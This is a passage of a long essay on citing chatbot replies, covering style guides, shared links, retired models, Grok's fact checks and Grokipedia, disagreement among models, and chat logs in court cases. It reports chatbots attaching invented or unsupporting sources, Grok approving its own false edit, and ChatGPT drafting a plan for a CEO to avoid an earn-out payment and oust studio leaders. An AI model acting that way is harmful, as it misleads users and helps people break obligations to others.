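A group can correct a mistake that one member got from a chatbot only if the others can see what the chatbot wrote. Readers of a paper that quotes a chatbot need to see the chatbot's response for the same reason. The American Psychological Association (APA), whose citation style many disciplines use, at first assumed that readers could not see it.

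### How the style guides changed

In *How to cite ChatGPT*, McAdoo (2023) of the APA Style team wrote that chats are "not retrievable by other readers". APA style usually treats such material as personal communication, like a private letter, but here no person was communicating, so McAdoo adapted the format for software. The reference named OpenAI as the author, gave the version of ChatGPT and linked to the tool's front page. Because the reference contained no information about the particular reply, McAdoo advised writers to quote the prompt and put long replies in an appendix.

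OpenAI introduced shared links about seven weeks after that post. APA changed its advice on 9 September 2025. According to Oklahoma State University's *AI in Academic Research and Writing*, writers should now cite a specific chat whenever this would help readers, giving the chat's date, title and link. They can still cite the tool in general if citing the chat would be unhelpful or unethical. Trinity University (2025) adds that they can also do this if no shareable link exists. Augusta University notes that writers who use an assistant only to search don't need to cite it, but should read and cite what it found.

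The Modern Language Association (MLA) had revised its rules a month earlier, and St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides* quote them at length. The Chicago Manual of Style gives its rules in *Citation, Documentation of Sources*. University of Greenwich's *Referencing for generative AI* reproduces the 2026 format of OSCOLA, a British style for legal writing.

| | APA | MLA | Chicago | OSCOLA |
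|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | None | None in a note | The company, in the reference list |
| Model version | Optional | As specific as possible | Missing from the current example | Not in the format |
| Prompt | Not in the reference | In the title or the text | In the text or the note | In the reference |
| Link | To the chat | To the chat if possible, otherwise to the tool | To the chat, in a formal note | None |

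MLA's format is the most useful if the link stops working. A reader would still know what the writer asked and which model replied, whereas an APA reference might leave only a title generated by the tool, such as "High school grammar concepts". APA used to require the model's name, but Prague University of Economics and Business' *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA* lists this among the requirements dropped in September 2025. This helps people who can't find the name on their screen, but it removes the detail most likely to explain why a later reader gets a different answer.

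Chicago is the least demanding style, since most writing only needs to name the tool in the sentence, as in "The following recipe for pizza dough was generated by ChatGPT". Okanagan College explains that Chicago groups AI conversations with personal communications and social media posts, which writers normally leave out of the bibliography. A chat can be included if other people can open it. Massey University's *AI platforms* warns that the address in the writer's browser generally doesn't work for anyone else, and suggests saving the chat with an outside service.

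### The case against citing chats

Many universities still tell students not to cite a chatbot as a source. OsloMet's *Veiledning for bruk av kunstig intelligens i studentoppgaver* says that others should be able to find the same information, and that this is impossible because the chatbot writes a new text each time. Uppsala University's *Cite using APA* says that the text is neither reliable nor reproducible.

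Lack of reproducibility is a weak argument against citing chatbots now that shared links exist. Historians can't reproduce an interview word for word either, but they can deposit a transcript. Unreliability is a better reason, and on that basis NTNU's *Artificial intelligence in student papers* rules that language models "cannot be cited for facts". Uppsala and Abertay University allow an exception when the reply is the subject, for example when a student analyses a claim the chatbot made up.

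Thomas Basbøll, who writes for the library at Copenhagen Business School, goes further in Inframethodology's *Why You Can’t Cite ChatGPT*. He argues that the output is only a prediction of likely words, so no author was expressing anything until the writer adopted them. After that, the words are the writer's own, and leaving out a citation cannot be plagiarism. Writers may still mention asking ChatGPT if it matters to the argument, as they might mention a Google search. But he thinks citing it is as uninformative as saying they "found something on the internet".

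That comparison was fair when a reference led only to ChatGPT's front page, but a link to the exact chat is much more informative. Students should also be careful with the point about plagiarism, because OsloMet considers it misconduct to copy AI text without telling the reader. The attractive part of Basbøll's view is that the writer can't blame the machine for a bad sentence.

Nogueira and Rein (2024) raise a different worry about responsibility in *The Case for Not Citing Chatbots as Information Sources (Part II)*. When a reference names Darwin, readers know who made the claim and where to find it. A reference that names OpenAI suggests that the company made the claim, although publishers agree that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility. Nogueira and Rein also doubt that anyone could enforce a duty to cite chatbots, and they fear it would teach students that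 copying is fine as long as they add a reference. They want writers to disclose chatbots as tools, and they suggest a shared way to mark copied sentences that is clearly distinct from a source citation.

One reader objected that scholars have long cited personal communications, which nobody can check either. Nogueira and Rein replied that they had also made arguments that didn't depend on traceability, and a second reply was that a personal communication at least comes from a human. Their essay distinguishes citing to give credit for words from citing to show where information comes from. A third purpose is to show what somebody, or something, wrote. The arguments against citing chatbots are strong if Aino is writing an essay about the papacy, where she should cite the Vatican for Leo's election. They hardly apply if she complains to OpenAI that ChatGPT named the wrong pope, because the Vatican's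 page can't show what ChatGPT wrote and she needs the chat.

### How often the links support the answer

For facts, then, writers should follow the assistant's links and cite the pages they find. This works only if the links are good. When McAdoo asked ChatGPT in 2023 for sources on the left and right brain, it listed five, one of which didn't seem to exist. Librarians in Copenhagen had been getting requests for books that nobody had written. About a year later, however, Basbøll found that AI had become much better at citing real sources.

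A chatbot can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In the broadcasters' mid-2025 study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 31% of replies had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions (EBU, 2025). Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its replies, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of its sourcing.

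The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, describes individual cases. One is the reply that told Yle that Francis was pope. The page it cited contained the right answer, so anyone who opened the link would have learned about Leo. Other cases would have been harder to catch:

- Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, before Sweden joined, so a reader had to notice the date as well as open the link.
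- Asked whether Türkiye is in the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article about enlargement goals for 2040. Neither the article nor the policy exists.
- Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A reader who opened the site would find no such denial, but would have to search it thoroughly to be sure.

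The most recent figure concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited sources failed to support one claim in nine. Some of those claims may still be true, since a true statement can have the wrong link attached. The figure also can't show whether sourcing has improved since 2025, because the broadcasters counted replies and this analysis counted claims. If each claim had an independent 8 in 9 chance of support, a summary with five claims would be fully supported (8/9)⁵ ≈ 55% of the time. Unsupported claims probably cluster in some summaries, so the share of fully supported ones would be higher.

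Most users won't notice these problems. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even a page that supports every word of an answer may be a bad source. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes chatbots that drew on an outlet under European sanctions. A reader who checked only whether the page matched the claim would have had more reason to believe the claim.

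Citing the source behind an answer is therefore good advice for writers who read and evaluate that source. Copying the assistant's links into a bibliography without checking them would be worse than citing the chat, because it would present sources the assistant chose as the writer's own reading.

### What a shared link keeps and leaves out

If Aino sends Joris a shared link, he can read her question and the reply that named Francis. He usually can't see the system prompt, her personal instructions or what the assistant had stored about her, and he may not be able to tell which model version replied. Any source links in the reply open the current versions of the pages, so if an editor has since replaced Francis with Leo, Joris may wrongly conclude that the assistant misread its source.

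He may also want to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Generative AI* notes that people who open a shared chat can continue it. Any new reply, perhaps from a newer version of the model, isn't part of what Aino cited. Writers should quote the passage they rely on so readers can tell where the original ended.

A shared ChatGPT link stops working when the conversation is deleted, so an author who clears out old chats can break a published reference. Someone who has already continued the chat keeps their own copy, but later readers have no way to find that person.

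Authors sometimes have good reasons to delete a shared chat. A link covers the whole conversation, and someone who wants to cite a paragraph about grammar may have mentioned an illness two messages earlier. Links can also reach far more people than the author intended. In summer 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, some about mental health and relationships. Users had ticked a box that made the chats "discoverable", apparently without always understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July and worked with search engines to take the pages down. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, where pressing the share button was enough to make a chat available to search engines.

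Citation doesn't require this exposure. A company can ask search engines to leave a shared page out of their results, and anyone with the address can still open it. The company could also let users share only the messages they choose, as long as the page showed that others were missing.

It is hard to make citations permanent while letting people withdraw private chats. After OpenAI had the shared ChatGPT pages removed from search results, the researcher Henk van Ess still found more than 100,000 shared chats in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages. Such copies can preserve a chat that a scholar has cited, but they can also expose someone who asked about a divorce. The best compromise is probably a separate button for publishing a citable copy, with a clear warning that the user may not be able to take it back.

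### When the model is gone

A saved chat shows what one version of a model wrote on one occasion. Researchers often want to know whether the same model would give the same answer again, and they need access to the model to find out.

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it. After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers through a programme, but their access depended on the company's goodwill.

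A dispute later that year showed how useful old versions are. The first draft of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in the March version of GPT-4 to 2.4% in the June version. But every number in the test was prime. Kapoor and Narayanan ran both versions on numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was really checking, so the drop reflected a change in GPT-4's usual answer rather than a lost skill. Kapoor and Narayanan could check the March result because OpenAI still offered that version alongside the June one.

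A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would now face that problem, because Anthropic has retired the model. If the researchers saved all their prompts and replies, others can still check the scoring and look for mistakes like the one about primes. But nobody outside the company can try new wording or new questions on the model. Where a provider's terms also restrict publishing the replies, as in the bird flu study, most readers can't rerun the experiment or read its data.

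Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. A retired version could therefore in principle run again, for example for a court or an auditor, but the promise doesn't give researchers access. Researchers do get access when a company publishes the weights, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer models had replaced it. Anyone who downloaded a copy can keep it whatever the company does later. Companies may hesitate to publish weights because competitors could study them and users could remove the safety training. They could instead run old versions for a few days each year and let researchers book time on them.

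Researchers can protect their work from model retirements too. If their question doesn't depend much on which model they use, they can choose one with open weights. If they want to study ChatGPT or Claude itself, they should anticipate the extra checks critics are likely to ask for and run them while the version is still available.

### How people cite things that change

Scholars already cite many things that change, and chatbot companies could borrow some of the methods. Wikipedia, for example, provides permanent links to old revisions, so readers can compare the text a writer cited with the current version. But old revisions display the current versions of templates, such as the boxes of facts that many articles share, so part of the page may be newer than its date. And if administrators delete an article, ordinary readers lose its old revisions too.

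Web archives save pages whose owners don't keep past versions. Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig found in 2014 that about half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the cited material. By then, Harvard's law library had started Perma.cc, which lets authors save a copy of a page when they cite it and put the copy's address in the footnote. The same method works for a shared chat and for the web pages that a chatbot's answer draws on. Authors should open the saved copy before relying on it, because archives sometimes fail to capture pages that a script assembles in the browser.

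Large datasets need another method because copying the whole collection for every footnote would be wasteful. The Research Data Alliance, an international group that works on data sharing, recommends citing a dated query:

1. The database keeps old values when somebody corrects them, and records the time of every change.
2. When a researcher extracts some data, the system stores the query and the time.
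3. It gives the stored query a permanent identifier, and saves a checksum, a short code calculated from the result that would change if any of the data did.
4. When a reader opens the identifier, the database runs the query on the data as it stood at that time and compares the checksum.

Suppose a paper counts the hot days at a weather station in 2024, and the station later corrects three readings. A reader can get both the original count and the corrected one, and check whether the difference affects the conclusion.

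Chatbot companies can't fully copy this method, because regenerating a reply is much harder than rerunning a query. They could still save the reply with a checksum, which would show that nobody had altered the copy since the author deposited it. The copy should come directly from the company's server, so that the author can't change it first.

### What a complete citation would contain

The styles in the table above cover different parts of the record, and none covers everything a reader might need. Bodleian Libraries' *Using AI to Support Academic Work* comes closer in its advice on declaring AI use, since a detailed declaration may include the prompts, a copy of all the interactions and the number of times the writer generated a reply to the same prompt. That number matters because a writer who asks ten times and quotes only the one convenient reply misleads the reader, even though the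 quotation is accurate.

For Aino's question, a complete citation might look like this. The details are invented.

| Part of the citation | Aino's entry | What Joris can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and its place in the chat | "Who is the Pope?", first message of a new chat | Check that she didn't ask a leading question |
| Words quoted | "The current pope is Francis." | Find the passage, even if someone continues the chat |
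| Product, company and model version | ChatGPT, OpenAI, GPT-4o | Look up whether the version is still available |
| Date and time | 28 May 2025, 14:05, Helsinki | See that Leo was already pope |
| Settings and personal information | Search on, memory off, no personal instructions | Rule out some reasons for the error |
| Number of replies and any editing | First of three; the other two named Leo XIV; unedited | See that the error was not consistent |
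| Sources the reply cited | One news page, with an archived copy from the same day | Check whether the page named Leo |
| Saved copy | Permanent address and checksum | Read the whole exchange after she deletes her account |

Even the shortest citation needs a date. Full Fact saw answers change from wrong to right within days. Without a date, Joris couldn't tell whether the assistant had made a mistake or Aino had asked before the election.

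The full eight-row record is for replies that somebody may dispute or rely on for something important. People shouldn't have to fill it in to credit a recipe for pizza dough. In the text itself, a short note would do, such as "ChatGPT (GPT-4o), reply to 'Who is the Pope?', OpenAI, 28 May 2025, first of three replies", followed by the address of the saved copy.

Aino could collect most of this herself in about ten minutes, but only OpenAI has the system prompt, the text the search tool passed to the model, and proof that the "GPT-4o" shown on her screen was the version that replied. A "cite this reply" button could save these with the exchange and return a permanent link. If the company wanted to keep its system prompt secret, it could publish a checksum of the prompt and show the text to an auditor in a dispute.

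## AI answers published for everyone to see

Some AI replies are already published automatically. On the social network X, users can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under someone else's post and ask whether it is true, and the reply appears in the same thread with a date and its own link. xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Readers can quote and dispute both, so these two cases can help show whether publishing AI answers brings the benefits people expect from reference works.

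### Fact checks under a post

According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact checks by Grok or Perplexity, which also answers on X, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that such requests made up 17.8% of a multilingual sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok.

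Few people see a typical answer. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, half of the replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply received no likes, reposts or replies. Such an answer can help two people settle an argument, but it can hardly serve as a shared reference point for a country.

X also has an older system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes about misleading posts. X displays a note under the post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note. Grok usually answered in about a minute, while the typical note appeared about seven hours after the first request to Grok.

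Grok could also tell people that a post was right. Of the posts it gave a clear verdict on, it judged 51.4% true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but X doesn't display such notes.

The replies are less useful to anyone who doubts them, because only 30% named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts that users had asked about were no longer available, and readers learn little from a reply that confirms a post they can't see.

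### Grok's verdicts and human ones

Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren cite the latest version of the paper, in which Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Bobek and colleagues cite an earlier version, in which Grok's figure was 54.5%. The paper's versions are numbered, so readers can work out that both quotations are accurate.

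The latest figures are favorable to Grok, but they don't show that it is as accurate as a professional fact-checker. If fact-checkers disagree with each other in two cases out of five, many of the posts are probably hard to rate, and Grok's agreement with one fact-checker is only weak evidence that it is right.

Full Fact offers clearer cases, because its staff had investigated each claim. From February 2026 they put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, mostly about pictures and videos, and Grok appears in 26 of the 39 entries on their list. The list doesn't give an error rate, but it does show what happened once a correction was available:

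- Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real. All of them corrected this after Full Fact published its article.
- Grok said that an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances showed a real arson attack in London. It later gave the right answer and cited the fact check.
- Grok said that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had accused the UK of losing its "moral compass". It later withdrew this, but then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.
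- Grok accepted a faked photo of people forming a human chain around a power plant in Iran, and did so again after the fact check appeared.

Full Fact tested the models through their APIs, so the Grok answers it collected were not replies posted on X. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures, which may have made them harder to answer. But X users had relied on Grok for similar questions during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that fake strikes and recycled footage flooded social media during the war.

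Even when Grok starts giving the right answer, only people who ask later benefit. The wrong reply stays under the post on X unless somebody deletes it, and the person who received it has little reason to ask again. Other users could correct it in the thread, but most replies get no response. Bobek and colleagues also found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful Community Note, so the two systems seem to work separately. X could connect them by showing Community Notes volunteers which posts people keep asking Grok about.

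### An encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered too liberal. It started with about 885,000 entries and had over 6 million by August 2026. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopedias and found that 56% of the Grokipedia entries it collected came from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. Those entries were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia versions.

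The other entries relied on weaker sources. They were 3.2 times more likely than Wikipedia's entries on the same subjects to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. This measure favours Wikipedia, but few people would defend the 42 citations of Stormfront, a Nazi website. Indicator found that the heavily rewritten entries were often about sensitive topics, where readers most need good sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which compared 1,000 pairs of entries, found that companies and other commercial sources made up 19% of Grokipedia's citations in science and technology, compared with 11% of Wikipedia's.

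Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's entries about himself. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports 32 errors in a 5,600-word entry labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A second entry combined his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's 700-word entry had no errors, but Adair thought it gave too much space to trivial events and lacked criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find details they have missed.

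A reader who finds a mistake in Grokipedia can highlight the passage and suggest a change. Grok reviews the suggestion, and the entry's public log shows whether Grok has approved the change. In the first month, 4,506 contributors proposed 13,116 edits, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026). Decisions typically took about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that Grok approved about three-quarters of the factual corrections.

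Grok also suggests edits itself and then reviews them. Columbia Journalism Review describes one from 31 January 2026, in which Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. A batch of the files released the day before mentioned him several times. A mention doesn't imply wrongdoing, but the statement was false, and a reviewer prone to the same errors as the writer may not notice such a mistake.

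Grok stopped reviewing suggestions on 24 April 2026, and xAI made no announcement. By August, DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 pending suggestions. Some were requests for Grokipedia to mention that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had sold shares to the public in June. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok resumed its reviews in late September.

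The log contained errors. Grokipedia apparently rewrote its entries in March, and many old suggestions no longer matched a passage in the text. The log then listed them as rejected, even where Grok had accepted them and the changes were still in the text. This happened to nine of the ten edits readers made to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales in the launch week.

DiResta and Robertson could discover this because researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had saved the earlier log and the Wayback Machine had saved old pages. Renouard had exposed the story of Coster's printing press in much the same way, by finding the manuscript behind the printed book.

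### What fixed text provides and what editing adds

Grokipedia's text hardly changed for five months. Because it was stable, readers could still link to an entry, quote it and agree on which sentence was wrong, and thousands of them submitted corrections. But nobody applied the corrections, because readers couldn't edit the text and Grok had stopped editing it.

Wikipedia lets readers make most changes themselves and keeps a public record of who changed what. Its editors also argue about disputed changes in public, so readers can see the reasons for a decision.

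| | Grok's reply on X | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people link to the same text? | Yes, while the post stays up | Yes | Yes |
| What can a reader do about an error? | Reply, or ask Grok again | Suggest a change | Usually change it directly |
| Who decides on a correction? | Nobody in particular | Grok | Other editors |
| What record do readers have? | The thread | A log of suggestions, with errors | Earlier versions and discussions |

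Open editing also has drawbacks. Wikipedia depends on volunteers, whom Adair describes as overworked, and its rule against editing one's own biography kept him from improving his entry. An AI that finds missing facts and proposes changes could help, as long as people other than the AI's owner can check and reverse its decisions.

Mistakes in a public entry can also reach people who never open it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Someone who gets a wrong answer this way may see only a private chat, but others can still find the error in the public entry.

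### Whether different assistants give the same facts

Public answers would do more to give a society common facts if everyone consulted the same answers. Renault and colleagues found that on X, people who ask Grok for fact checks lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. This split matters mainly when the chatbots disagree.

Lenz Research (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested how often AI models disagree about the same claim. It gave 1,000 claims from users of its fact-checking platform to five models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All of them could search the web, and each had to choose one of five verdicts, from "True" through "Mixed" to "False". At least one model differed from the others on 63% of the 997 claims with usable answers.

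| Largest gap between any two of the five verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as "True" and "Mostly True" | 40% |
| Two steps, such as "True" and "Mixed" | 12% |
| Three steps, such as "True" and "Mostly False" | 8% |
| "True" and "False" | 3% |

The headline figure makes the models seem further apart than they are. On 77% of the claims, the verdicts were the same or one step apart, and outright contradictions were rare. A claim counts as a disagreement even if only one of the five models differs. But two people who ask two different models would get exactly the same verdict about 63% of the time, averaged over the ten possible pairs.

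Some of the remaining disagreement came from how readily the models used the middle of the scale. Gemini rated only 7% of the claims "Mostly True", while Sonar rated 28% that way. Each model rated each claim only once, so part of the difference could also be the variation a single model shows when asked the same question again. For 142 claims, the answer listed under Claude Fable 5 came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable had not returned a usable answer.

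Lenz offers fact checks, so it benefits if people conclude that one chatbot isn't enough. But it publishes its method and makes clear that the study measures disagreement, not accuracy, since nobody established the correct verdicts. The study used claims that people thought worth checking, and the models would presumably agree more often on well-known facts. Even so, a 3% rate of flat contradiction is a problem for anyone who thinks of "what AI says" as a single authority. The models' confidence ratings give little warning, since they were 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of answers.

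### Too much sameness

For questions with many good answers, the opposite worry is that models answer too much alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 replies to each from every model. Most of the metaphors from 25 models compared time to a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

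The average similarity between replies from different models, measured with sentence embeddings, was between 0.71 and 0.82. Replies to randomly paired requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but that comparison exaggerates the effect because any two metaphors about time share a subject. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating the random pairs as a matched baseline. A fairer test would compare the models with 25 people given the same task. Still, a person who asks several chatbots hoping for different ideas may be disappointed.

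Sameness may also narrow the facts that people come across. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each. They split the replies into 70 million individual claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. To measure variety, they used a formula that ecologists apply to species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

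Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If four claims are equally common, *D* is 4. If one of the four makes up 85% and the others 5% each, *D* falls to about 1.8, because most readers will see the same claim.

The pages that Google returned for each topic scored 3,110 on average for their range of claims, 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the most varied model. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers had too little text from the search results to capture their full variety.

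The study also found that most newer models gave a wider range of claims than older ones, and that letting a model draw on web pages raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of the common claims. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of using web pages could disappear if AI comes to write most of them, which gives companies a reason to be careful about searching sites such as Grokipedia.

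A higher variety score isn't always better, because a false claim adds to variety as much as a true one. Hardly anyone reads the 40 pages per topic that the researchers collected, either. The comparison matters more for groups than for individuals. Ten people who open different pages can bring different facts to a discussion, while ten people who ask a chatbot are more likely to bring the same ones.

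Some people's knowledge also disappears more than others'. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local history and public figures matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the Wikipedia in the country's main language. The researchers asked in English, so some difference is natural, but the difference means an English speaker may never learn how people in those countries describe their own past.

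### Different verdicts in similar words

The studies can find that models disagree about verdicts and still sound alike because they measure different things. Suppose two assistants assess the claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from space. Both explain that the wall is invisible from the Moon and very hard to make out from low orbit. One concludes "False". The other concludes "Mixed" because it counts low orbit as space and gives more weight to the words "very hard". Lenz would record a two-step disagreement, while sentence embeddings would show that the replies are nearly identical.

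Much of the models' training text is probably similar, so they tend to mention the same facts and qualifications. But a verdict also depends on where a model separates "Mixed" from "False", which may differ with each company's training. People could therefore get the same few points from every assistant and still reach different conclusions.

Publishing the replies wouldn't solve this by itself, but it would let readers see whether a dispute is about the facts or about the label. Assistants could also state the evidence before the verdict and link to a source that both sides can open. Aino and Joris need the same answer when they ask who the Pope is, but if both have to give a speech about growing old, it would be better if they didn't both compare time to a river. For open-ended requests like the speech, assistants could offer several quite different answers at once.

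## Chat logs as evidence in courts, public records and regulation

A chatbot's wrong answer about an airline's refunds can cost a customer money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduced fare. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

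### What the customer could show

Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes from it at length. An airline employee had also admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", so nobody disputed what it had told Moffatt.

Air Canada argued that the reply linked to a page with the correct rule, and that the company wasn't liable for what a chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, answered the first argument by saying that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. He thought the second argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and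 awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. The airline was therefore liable for the chatbot's statement whether or not a chatbot can assert anything in the philosophers' sense.

Moffatt's screenshot was enough because Air Canada accepted it. If Air Canada had called it a fake, Moffatt would have needed the airline's own copy of the chat.

A German case shows that a claimant may need little evidence beyond the chat log. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in a case about a beauty clinic whose chatbot had answered three questions about the two doctors who ran it. The chatbot called them specialists in "plastic and aesthetic surgery", then "aesthetic medicine", then "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had a specialist qualification, and the last two titles don't exist.

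The clinic argued that nobody could establish why the chatbot had given these answers. The cause might have been the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination, and the website texts the chatbot drew on were correct. The court held the clinic responsible anyway, because the clinic had enough control over the chatbot. After a consumer association complained, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

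So the association could win without an audit trail, but it needed a record of the replies, because a German injunction has to specify exactly what it forbids. The court did this by attaching the record to the judgment. It also noted that the questions had not been leading, and left open whether a company would be liable for a false answer that a user had provoked. A claimant should therefore save the question as well as the reply.

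The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and that they check what they read. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It cited no study for this, though few ChatGPT users say they click through to the sources. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal.

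Other courts and lawmakers are moving the same way. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that another German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their own websites tell people. That seems fair where a business describes its own fares or staff. It is less clear that the same rule would apply to a general assistant that gets other facts wrong. The Google case is the closer precedent for those errors.

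### A deleted chat and the copies that survived

In Delaware, a chat record counted against the user. The South Korean game publisher Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well enough. By May 2025, Krafton forecast that it would owe $192 million to $242 million of this. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, turned to ChatGPT for help avoiding the payment.

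According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, Kim then told a colleague that ChatGPT had started to answer that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He set up a task force at ChatGPT's suggestion, and it wrote him a strategy in case negotiations failed. The strategy included winning over the studio's fans, locking the studio out of the online shop where it would have published its next game, and preparing a legal defence. The court found that Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month and then dismissed the studio's three leaders. In March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had no valid cause to dismiss them. eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT’s Recommendations Key in Defendant’s Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026) reports that the court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for reaching the sales target, but left damages for later.

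Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The court read copies of ChatGPT's replies that Kim had pasted into messages to colleagues, which Krafton had to hand over. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* nevertheless describes the chat logs as a virtual "witness" to his intentions. The other side also wanted Kim's original questions, but Krafton answered that they "no longer exist", according to Potomac Law's *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (2026).

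The surviving record was therefore mostly the part Kim had chosen to share. Nobody can now check whether he asked ChatGPT for a way round the contract or asked a neutral question and got an aggressive plan. The missing logs probably made little difference to the result, because other messages showed the plan clearly enough. Kim replied "Set a date" when a colleague wrote that it might be easier "to just do a takeover".

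Under American law, people must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Potomac Law says the chats predate that point. But on 2 June, the day the court says Kim turned to ChatGPT, a colleague had warned him that dismissing the leaders could expose the company to a lawsuit. In its strategy, ChatGPT advised Krafton to "log all communications".

### Officials' chats as public records

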